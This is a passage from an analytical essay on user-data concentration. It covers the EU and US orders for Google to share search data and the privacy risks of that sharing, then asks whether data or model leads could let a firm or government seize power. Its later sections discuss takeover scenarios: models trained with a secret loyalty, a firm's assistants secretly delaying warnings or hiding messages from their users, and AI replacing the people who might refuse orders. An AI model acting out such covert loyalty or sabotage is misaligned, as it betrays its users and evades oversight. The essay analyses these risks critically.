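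Recipients may not use the data to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers or systematically copy Google's results. OpenAI, for example, could use it to improve the system that finds web pages for ChatGPT, but not to train ChatGPT's underlying model. The decision therefore targets Google's dominance in search rather than any lead in AI capability. Even in search, the Bing study suggests that the data would barely change Google's market share, though a small engine would gain more from it than Bing would.

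Google must start sharing search data in January 2027 unless a court intervenes. It challenged the order at the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026, according to Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026). It also asked for interim measures, according to Cybernews' *Google takes EU to court over data access* (2026). Google argues that the order could expose people's private searches. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that competes on privacy, thinks the data's anonymisation is sound. Both positions suit the companies' business interests, but sharing search data does raise a real privacy problem.

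### Searches that identify people

A small rival gains most from data on rare searches, which are also the most likely to reveal who made them. On the Bing curve, 30 more searches raise the click-through rate by about 2.1 percentage points for a query that an engine has received once, but by only 0.02 points for one it has received 1,000 times.

In 2006 the internet company AOL published some 20 million searches, with a number in place of each user's name. Reporters at the New York Times identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, by piecing together all the searches under her number, which individually revealed little. She had looked for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname.

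Google's original dataset protected people by including a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. The Commission found that this removed 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries. The July decision instead withholds very long searches and those that contain a rare term. According to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*, a word counts as rare if fewer than 50 people have used it. The table applies the two rules to invented searches.

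| Search | Google's original rule | The Commission's rule | Value to a small rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| weather leipzig | Shared | Shared | Low |
| vegan cake without nuts leipzig sunday | Withheld | Shared | High |
| A private person's unusual full name, with "divorce" | Withheld | Withheld | High |
| retired trumpeter parkinsons leipzig jobs | Withheld | Shared | High |

The trumpeter's search is the hardest case. Every word in it is common, but perhaps only one man in Leipzig fits the description, and a former colleague might guess who he is. Google must put each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. That hides the man from someone who knows only where he lives and what phone he has, but not from someone who recognises him from the words of the search.

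The colleague would learn about one search rather than a history like the widow's. Google must remove account details and exact times, which makes it hard to link the man's searches. Recipients must also keep the data separate from their other records and may not try to identify anyone. But these last two protections are contractual, and a dishonest employee could ignore them.

The anonymisation also protects only the person searching. Someone whose name is common enough to pass the filter may appear in another person's query. Anu Talus (2026), chair of the European Data Protection Board, stressed in a letter to the Commission that the GDPR still protects such people, and that both Google and the recipients are responsible for their data. She also asked the Commission to monitor closely how the measures work.

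The Commission counts the data as anonymous partly because of the contracts it has imposed, and accepts that a breach of those contracts could make the data personal again. European Law Blog points out that it is unclear whether a national privacy regulator could order stronger safeguards if it decided that the existing ones were too weak even when everyone obeyed them. The DMA forbids national authorities to contradict the Commission's decisions, but it also requires compliance with the GDPR.

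### The American order

In August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones from Apple, Samsung and others. Google paid more than $20 billion a year for these deals. After a second trial, Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let the payments continue as long as the contracts come up for bidding every year. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* reports that Google must also give some rivals a one-time snapshot of its search data. The snapshot will go out of date, unlike the continuing supply of data that the European decision provides.

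Under the order, "qualified competitors", companies that meet set conditions, will get part of Google's index of web pages and data on what users search for and click on (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). For a time they can also show Google's results as their own, for at most 40 per cent of their queries in the first year and a falling share after that. The order lasts six years. Sharma thinks the order's success depends entirely on these provisions, because the court accepted that no rival could outbid Google for the default contracts.

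Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned. Failing that, it wants companies such as OpenAI denied access to the data, arguing that their products "did not even exist" in the period the case covered, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The court has scheduled oral arguments for January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

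Carrying out the order has been slow. In May 2026 Mehta refused to pause it because any sharing was still months away. On 30 October he said he was worried that the preparations were dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November the committee that oversees the order told him that Google could supply its results to AI companies while blocking "grounding", the use of search results to make a model's answers accurate and current. A chatbot could then presumably display Google's results but not base its answers on them, the use that would help it most.

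More than two years after the ruling, the main data remedy was still being prepared. In Europe, the date set for the improved dataset is nearly three years after Google was first required to share data. These delays may do little harm in search, where Google has led for decades, but they matter more in AI, where the leading models overtake one another every few months.

### Taking data to another assistant

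The woman who wanted to leave assistant A after two years would have some help from European law. The GDPR entitles her to a machine-readable copy of the personal data she has provided, which regulators take to include records of her activity but not what A has inferred from that data. The company behind A normally has a month to respond. The DMA provides a stronger right to free, continuous, real-time access, so that a rival could keep its copy up to date, but only for designated services. Under the Commission's July list, this right covers someone's YouTube history but not what Gemini has stored about them.

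A second decision of 16 July requires Google, from July 2027, to let Android users start a rival assistant by voice, as they can now start Google's by saying "Hey Google". The rival will be able to book a taxi in another app, suggest replies to messages or answer questions about a place the user recently visited. About 60 per cent of EU users have an Android phone, so this could remove much of the advantage of being preinstalled. Anita Srinivasan has proposed something similar for the United States, where Mehta's order restricts exclusive contracts but does not cover how assistants choose and present answers. She wants users to be able to reassign the button or phrase that starts an assistant, and assistants to name their sources.

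Users may not take up these options in large numbers. PPC Land's *EU forces 90 dominant Google to share its search data* cites a University of Antwerp analysis which found that about six million people in the EU had switched to the Firefox browser because of the DMA, while Google kept about 90 per cent of the search market.

The DMA could do more if the Commission designated AI assistants or cloud services. Virtual assistants and cloud computing are on the Act's list of services that can qualify. But to qualify automatically, a service normally needs 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, a test that fits a shop or an app store better than a chatbot. When the Commission began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025, it had not designated any cloud service or virtual assistant. It expected the investigations to take about a year.

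### Opening data up or bargaining over it

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, an Oxford professor who studies internet governance, thinks most of these rules miss the cause of concentration. In *Why Data Should Be Shared*, a 2025 article for the IMF, he argues that if authorities broke up Meta, another platform would take its place, because the market would still reward whoever had the most data. He also argues that asking individuals for consent fails because managing permissions takes time and brings each person little in return, so almost everyone leaves it to others.

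He would require firms to give others access to data, especially data that isn't personal. His precedents include the free GPS signal and a 1950s American antitrust settlement that made AT&T license its transistor patents without charge, which helped start Silicon Valley. Access rules also spare small companies the cost of negotiating licences. Firms that can't profit from keeping data to themselves would have to compete on how well they use it.

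But his argument depends on a strong data feedback loop, and the loop measured at Bing was weak. If Google's users stay mainly out of habit, opening its data won't bring many of them to a rival. A break-up could also separate the records held on each person. If different companies owned WhatsApp and Instagram, neither would automatically have a person's records from both. That would reduce consolidation even if each company dominated its own market.

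Mayer-Schönberger's main example also shows how privacy rules can limit the benefits of data sharing. Google built its spellchecker from the mistakes in billions of searches, and spelling suggestions are among the uses the Commission wants to support. But the privacy filter removes rare words, including unusual misspellings, so rivals will see common mistakes and miss many of the rarer ones.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes making data harder to take by having journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate with AI companies. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and the firms with the most money and computing power get most of its value. By bargaining together, people who supply data could demand payment,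 reports on how a company uses the data, or a ban on some uses. Governments would have to confirm that this doesn't break antitrust law, which usually forbids sellers to fix prices together. Researchers would need better ways of measuring how much a set of data improves a model.

Mayer-Schönberger wants to make data easier to use, while Vincent and colleagues want to put obstacles in the way. Which approach is better depends partly on what small firms lack. If they have computers and ideas but no data, access helps them. But if the largest firms can make more of any data that becomes available, opening it up may strengthen those firms. Vincent and colleagues make a similar point about open-weight models, which are most useful to people with the money to run them.

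Diminishing returns also weaken collective bargaining. By the Bing estimates, a search engine that lost a tenth of its click data would lose only about 0.1 of a percentage point in click-through rate, so an enormous number of users would have to withhold their data to put pressure on it. Specialists such as radiologists have more leverage because they produce information that AI developers can't easily get elsewhere, so a union of radiologists could probably win better terms than a union of Gmail users.

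### More firms with the same data

Sharing can reduce one firm's dominance while increasing the number of organisations able to watch people. Google has made a version of this objection to the July decision, complaining that Europeans' private searches would go to unknown companies, as Bluewin's *Brussels Puts Pressure on Alphabet* reports. Suppose each company that holds a dataset has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With one holder, the chance of a leak is 2 per cent. With eleven it is

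$$1-(1-0.02)^{11}\approx 20\%$$

Each company that holds the data is also one more that a government could order to hand it over. The Commission accepts that it matters who receives the data, since the decision excludes firms under EU sanctions and firms controlled by countries that pose serious security risks.

The harm from a leak would depend on the data. The search dataset contains no accounts or histories, so it would be of little use for tracking someone. Portability is riskier because the copy has to be complete and carry the person's name to be useful. It gives the woman more freedom to leave assistant A, but if she moves two years of mail and memories to B and doesn't delete them from A, both companies can read them.

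Mayer-Schönberger partly avoids the objection by focusing on non-personal data. But a firm's power over people comes mainly from the personal data it holds, so an access rule limited to other data would not reduce that power. Sharing the personal data as well would give the same power to more firms. To reduce it, the law would have to make firms collect less personal data, delete more of it, or keep each person's records apart. Rules against combining data attempt the last of these, but they don't apply if the user consents.

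## From a lead in data to takeover: the missing steps

Suppose the law changes little, and one firm keeps its users' data, its customers and the best model. It would be very rich and hard to compete with, but it would not yet rule anyone. The sixth premise is that this kind of power is enough for takeover, meaning control that others can no longer remove.

Writers on AI safety often call the strongest form of such power a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The premise requires less, since control of one country would count as a takeover. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes a *major strategic advantage*, which is only enough to "pose a catastrophic risk to human society". That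 term is useful because an AI might do enormous damage without taking over, but it measures harm rather than control. A firm whose AI could black out a country for a month might have a major strategic advantage, but it would still need some way to make the country's army, courts and tax offices obey it.

### What a takeover requires

People who discuss Bostrom's idea sometimes point to the Spanish conquests of the sixteenth century, when a few hundred soldiers with better weapons brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. Weapons were only part of the explanation. The Spaniards took rulers hostage, local enemies of the empires joined them in large numbers, and European diseases killed much of the population. A firm would also need more than good technology:

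- a lead in AI so large that nobody can match or block what the firm does with it
- the means to act on that lead, including money, computing power, infrastructure and eventually force
- people who will carry out its orders, or machines that can replace them
- a government and rival firms that fail to stop it in time.

User data contributes little to a firm's lead in AI. On the evidence so far, it improves models somewhat, and the best models have been months ahead of their rivals. A decisive lead would have to come mostly from other sources.

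Google and Meta use what they know about people to sell advertising, and they spend much of the income on data centres. This income may well be the largest contribution that user data makes to AI capability, although money from oil or investors would buy the same chips.

Infrastructure is easy to confuse with data because the same firms have both. Google can send a software update to a huge number of Android phones. That power could be dangerous if misused, but Google would still have it after deleting every user's history. User data also cannot replace soldiers in a takeover by force.

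User data could help a firm avoid being stopped. It might learn from a regulator's private mail that an investigation is coming, or find out which journalist has a source inside the company. But a warning only gives the firm more time to prepare, and it would still need a way to deal with the authorities when they act.

### Who carries out the orders

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow, including the heads of the army and the KGB, tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had tanks in the streets but failed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

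Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups that this need for cooperation has been one of the main protections against seizures of power. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that protection. They described three ways in which a small group might exploit such AI. A head of state could insist that military AI systems obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into models that the army and the government later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had much weaker systems.

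None of these routes depends on user data. Planting a secret loyalty takes access to the training process, and keeping the best systems for oneself takes control of the computers they run on. Data could, however, help plotters choose their accomplices. Suppose a plot needs $n$ people, each of whom has a chance $p$ of refusing or talking, and one such person is enough to ruin it. If they decide independently, the chance that the plot holds together is

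$$P=(1-p)^n$$

| Chance that each person refuses or talks | Plot needs 100 people | Plot needs 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 1% | 37% | 90% |

Replacing 90 of the 100 people with AI raises the chance from under 1 per cent to 60 per cent. Keeping all 100 but choosing them better, with the help of their private messages, raises it to 37 per cent. (The rates are invented, and a real coup can survive a few refusals.)

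Choosing people better is the more doubtful of these improvements. It requires predicting what someone will do in a situation they have never faced, and the AI in Park's study was much better at predicting people's survey answers than their choices with real money. Screening also stops working as plots grow. If a coup needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or revealing the plot, the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000.

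Blackmail is a simpler use of the same records. A mail provider might know about a general's debts or a judge's affair. But blackmail would require the records of perhaps a few thousand powerful people, and the other billions of accounts would add nothing. A hostile intelligence service that broke into those few thousand accounts could blackmail their owners as easily as Google could.

### A firm with the data and a mediocre model

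In the most literal version of the fear, one firm has everybody's user data and an AI a year or two behind the best. The firm could sort private messages, which doesn't take a leading model. It could also change what people see in search results, keep customers who would rather leave, and probably find something to use against a critic.

But it could not use its AI to outwit a government that had better AI. It could rent a better model, as Apple does from Google, but the supplier could end the arrangement, as OpenAI plans to do with Cursor. It would still need nearly all its employees, any of whom might go to the police. To take over a country, such a firm would need the country's own security forces on its side, and they would then be in a strong position to get rid of the firm.

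### A firm with the best model and no user data

Conversely, a laboratory could have the best model in the world but no mail service, social network or shopping records. Its chance of getting a decisive lead would depend largely on whether its AI could speed up AI research.

Forethought expects this to begin in earnest when a company's AI could make as much research progress without people as its researchers could without the AI. Together they might then achieve about ten times as much as the people alone, because they have different strengths. The company would not need a growing supply of data, since it can use the same data in many experiments, and progress in software means getting the same ability from less data and computing power.

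Computing power is a more serious obstacle. Some algorithmic improvements help only when developers train larger models on more data. Forethought thinks that if these account for half of all progress, a fixed supply of chips might well prevent research from accelerating. It also expects the work to slow once AI has learned what it can from human experts and must produce better examples than any that exist. These obstacles, rather than a lack of user data, make the laboratory's path to a decisive lead uncertain.

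This firm poses a greater capability threat than the data firm because it can get data more easily than the data firm can use a billion inboxes to develop a better learning algorithm. It could attract users with a better product, buy records from brokers or, if it were willing to break the law, have its AI steal them.

The laboratory would still start without an army. It might have its AI design weapons, but somebody would have to build them, and factories take time and attract attention. Hacking is faster because it needs only computers, but an AI that could break into a ministry's network could not necessarily make the ministry's staff follow instructions.

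### A firm with both

In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments and warned that they could "use their AI products to brainwash their massive consumer user base". He thinks an AI that had got to know someone over years could shape that person's opinions far more effectively than today's propaganda. Nobody has tested persuasion that strong. In the experiments so far, personal data added little to persuasion, and most of the effect faded within months.

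If officials relied on personal agents from a firm with the best model and everybody's data, the firm could also use those agents to delay a warning, hide a message or leave a meeting out of a calendar, without having to change anyone's mind. On the day of an attempted coup, a few hours of confusion among the people meant to stop it could matter more than years of advertising.

For this, the firm would need the agents' access to accounts more than its store of old records. It would also need the agents to work reliably against their users when told to, and nobody at the firm to notice or object beforehand. This would be hard to hide in a product that outside researchers examine every day. Still, this is the most dangerous of the purely corporate cases, because the firm could interfere with the response as well as prepare the attempt.

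### A government that takes the data and the models

A firm's data and models can help someone take over a state even if no one at the firm wants power. A government could obtain them by ordering the firm to hand them over, putting its own people in charge, or making threats, as Hegseth tried with Anthropic's model. A company's promise about how it will use its data protects people only while the company controls the servers.

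A government already has soldiers, police, prisons and officials who are used to obeying it. Its leader may lack only a way to find opponents, which user data helps with, and a way to manage without the people who would refuse an unlawful order, which capable AI might provide. Amodei worries about the same combination in democracies. Their safeguards against using the army and intelligence services on their own populations rely partly on the need for many people to take part, and AI tools need few operators.

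| Case | Lead in AI | Force | People it still needs | Likeliest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the user data, mediocre model | None | None | Most of its staff and a friendly state | Police, courts and better AI elsewhere |
| Best model, no user data | Decisive only if AI research speeds up a great deal | None at first | Few, if AI can replace its staff | A government that notices in time |
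| Both | The same | None at first | Few, and it knows more about them | The same, but with more warning |
| A government with a firm's data and models | The same as the firm's | Army and police | Officials and soldiers, until AI can replace them | Courts, elections and refusals to obey |

The government is the closest of the four to a takeover. It doesn't need a decisive lead over the rest of the world to stay in power at home, and a model some months behind the best might be enough. A large store of user data is also more useful to the government than to the other three, because it can arrest the people it identifies.

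Amodei's list of dangerous actors puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and finally AI companies. He has an obvious interest in putting companies last, but he gives a good reason for it. Companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would have to build would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

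### Rivals with similar data and similar models

People who doubt that user data could lead to takeover often point out that several firms hold comparable data. This is a good reason to doubt that the data will give one of them much better AI, but it does little to prevent misuse. Two countries with missiles can deter each other, but one firm's data does not stop another from using its own. If Google knows where a general spends his evenings, it can use that information even if a phone company has it too.

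Another common objection is that computing power and algorithms matter more than data. This is probably right, and it removes most of the reason to think that the firm with the most data will take over, but it doesn't make a takeover by another firm less likely. The firms that lead in data also overlap with those that lead in computing power and algorithms. Google, for example, has the data, the chips and the researchers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a separate feedback loop for computing power, which makes better models possible. Better models attract customers, whose payments buy more computing power. Competition between models may also hide their dependence on the same few suppliers of chips and cloud services.

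The most direct objection to a decisive advantage is that any lead would probably be too small. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes this objection before arguing against it. The objection is that large jumps in technology are rare, and one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Rivals would also trade or steal ideas, so some would always be only slightly weaker than the leader and could form a coalition against it.

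The best reply is that a short lead can become a large one if progress speeds up. Suppose a firm is four months ahead when its AI begins to make research ten times as fast. Its nearest rival reaches the same point four months later and then speeds up by the same amount. The rival is still four months behind, but in those months the leader has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old speed. That is about the time between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the models of July 2026.

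The example assumes that nobody steals the leader's methods and that research becomes ten times as fast. If it becomes only twice as fast, the lead amounts to eight months. A coalition of the other firms and a few governments might cope with that, but it might not cope with 40 months, especially if it takes half the available time to agree that there is a problem.

### What firms depend on

A company exists because a state recognises it. Courts enforce its contracts, banks hold its money, and the police remove trespassers from its data centres. If its executives tried to seize power, the state could freeze the company's accounts, cut off its electricity and arrest them. This is the strongest reason to doubt that a company could take over, and having more user data does not weaken it. AI would weaken it only if it let the company use force itself, or disable the people and systems that would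 normally respond.

Dependence on chips is a weaker protection against takeover. Most AI companies rely on processors from Nvidia, whose advanced chips are made mainly in Taiwan. A government or supplier could therefore stop a firm from growing by withholding chips. But the chips already in its data centres would keep working for years, so a takeover attempt that took only a few months would not need new ones.

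Employees can stop a company more quickly. In November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. This shows how much power an AI company's staff can have, but they used it to restore their leader. Employees who are loyal to him or own valuable shares may not be much of a check on him. A threat to resign would also matter much less if AI did most of the research and engineering.

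Customers could also leave if they knew what the firm was doing. Businesses might switch suppliers quickly if they thought theirs was about to commit a crime. But someone who depends on a personal agent for work and banking might wait to see what happens. Even if customers left, a firm with enough computing power and money in reserve could manage without them for a while.

Large firms are also slow and divided. Google employees invented the Transformer, and Google had DeepMind, its own chips and billions of users, yet it struggled to release a chatbot, and OpenAI and Anthropic got ahead of it for a time. A firm this slow and divided seems unlikely to organise a coup. One reply is that AI could make large organisations faster, since copies of a model can share information without meetings and do not compete for promotion. Another is that a takeover might need only a small group with access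 to the most capable systems, which may even benefit from keeping the rest of the company unaware.

If AI replaced staff, the protections that employees and bureaucracy provide would largely disappear. A fast lead in research would weaken the protection from rivals and the chip supply. The state's ability to use force would remain a protection until machines could match it. This is another reason to worry more about a government that has such machines than about a company that would have to fight a government.

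### Firms that are too costly to govern

In a slower version of the fear, nobody plans a takeover, but people and governments come to depend on a few firms until it is too hard to make those firms do anything they don't want to do. Amodei told the investor Nikhil Kamath that power had become concentrated in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Fortune (2026) reported.

The concept of *tech extensity*, a term a critic coined in 2026, gives a good account of how this could happen. A company becomes extensive when its products are so deeply integrated into other systems that removing them is impractical. It doesn't need a monopoly or the best product. Dependence on the company grows and seldom shrinks because it can expand at little cost, while users and governments would find it very costly to leave. The critic compares this to 2008, when governments rescued banks because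 letting them fail would have done even more damage, and suggests that a technology company could similarly become "too big to govern".

TikTok is weaker evidence than it looks that a company is hard to govern when users are attached to its product. The app went dark in the United States for about 14 hours in January 2025, users and politicians protested, and the government postponed the ban. A year later a joint venture took over the American business, with ByteDance keeping about a fifth, and Sensor Tower found that daily use stayed at around 95 per cent of its earlier level. Users were clearly attached to TikTok, but the government still forced one of the most popular apps in the world to change owners.

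Ireland's uncollected fines are a better example. Over six years, Ireland fined large technology companies more than €4 billion, and by January 2026 it had collected about €20 million. The delay was largely due to a court case that Meta and WhatsApp brought. Companies have a legal right to appeal fines, so the delay shows that enforcement is slow, not that they are above the law. If they lose every appeal and still don't pay, the case that they are ungovernable will be much stronger.

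The most striking example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which Ukraine's army came to rely on. Musk has said that he refused a request to activate it near Sevastopol, in Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. One executive had a say in a military operation because his company ran the satellites, and he would have had the same power if SpaceX had known nothing about Starlink's users.

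Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, describes a further stage, the *tech company singularity*, when a company becomes *fully general*. This means it could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year of effort, once its board and chief executive agreed to try. In 2022 he expected the first such singularity between 2027 and 2033, and he thought it might come before AI with the full range of human abilities.

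A fully general company would depend much less on its suppliers, because it could learn to replace them. It would also be hard for regulators to recognise, since Critch's definition includes companies that have this ability but choose not to use it. One reader objected that such a company would gain more by selling AI services to mining companies than by competing with them, because mining depends on slow processes such as getting government permits. A state might therefore keep some control, since even a company that mastered geology in a year could still have to wait for a permit.

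Marciniak, a physicist at the University of Gdańsk, writes about power that firms already have. A firm exercises *private governance* when its contracts and technical choices set important conditions of people's lives, and those people can't easily negotiate the conditions. He thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them.

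Suppose Google closes a small bakery owner's account because its software wrongly classed one of her messages as fraud. She loses her business mail, her customers' orders and her map listing. She can't find out which message caused the closure, and her appeal gets an automatic reply. This case meets all four of Marciniak's conditions. The mistake would be little more than an annoyance if she could restore everything at another provider by the afternoon, or if a person had to review the decision within a day.

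Marciniak accepts that concentration doesn't in itself violate rights, and that large firms can provide reliable services and make good tools widely available. His article reviews selected cases and doesn't measure how common the harm is. Some of the cases suggest that governments can still impose rules on large firms. Ireland changed its rules for connecting data centres to the electricity grid, Ohio introduced special tariffs for them, and a court in Chile required a data-centre project to consider climate effects. But he is probably right that public bodies will find it harder to check firms' claims if independent researchers can't afford enough computing power to test the leading models.

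### What would count as evidence

The slower version needs a test, because otherwise every long lawsuit will seem to confirm it. A government can still govern a firm if it can afford the harm that follows from enforcing its decisions. User data matters to this version because it increases that harm. In the earlier example of the woman with assistant A, switching to assistant B cost her about eight and a half hours. If a government had to shut down an agent with 100 million such users, and their time were worth $20 an hour, the cost would be

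$$100\ \text{million}\times 8.5\times \$20=\$17\ \text{billion}$$

If users could take four fifths of what the agent knew about them to its replacement, each would lose about 3.3 hours and the total would fall to $6.6 billion. These figures are only illustrations, but they suggest a reason for portability rules that has little to do with competition. Even if hardly anyone uses such a rule to switch, the firm knows that a government can act against it with less loss to users.

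Good evidence for the slower version would be a government that wins its case and then gives up the remedy because it would hurt too many people. Judge Mehta came fairly close to this when he let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, partly because a ban would have hurt Apple, browser makers and consumers, but he did order Google to share data. Clearer evidence would be a firm that openly defied a final court order without serious consequences, or a ministry that had the money and desire to move its mail and files to another supplier but couldn't do so within several years. Fines that firms pay and orders that they obey, even late, are evidence against the slower version.

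"Entrenchment" describes most of this situation better than "takeover." A firm too important for a government to break up may be able to keep its profits and delay laws it dislikes, but it doesn't command the police or decide who holds office. Several such firms might want different things from the government. "Entrenchment" also fits Zuboff's idea of power without a central commander.

The difference between a coup and entrenchment affects what a government should do. To prevent a coup, it would restrict who can control the most capable systems and check those systems for secret loyalties. To prevent entrenchment, it would make services easier to replace and keep the ability to run essential ones without any particular supplier. Entrenchment could still make a takeover easier, because a government that relies on a firm's agents to run its ministries would have trouble switching them off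 during a takeover attempt.
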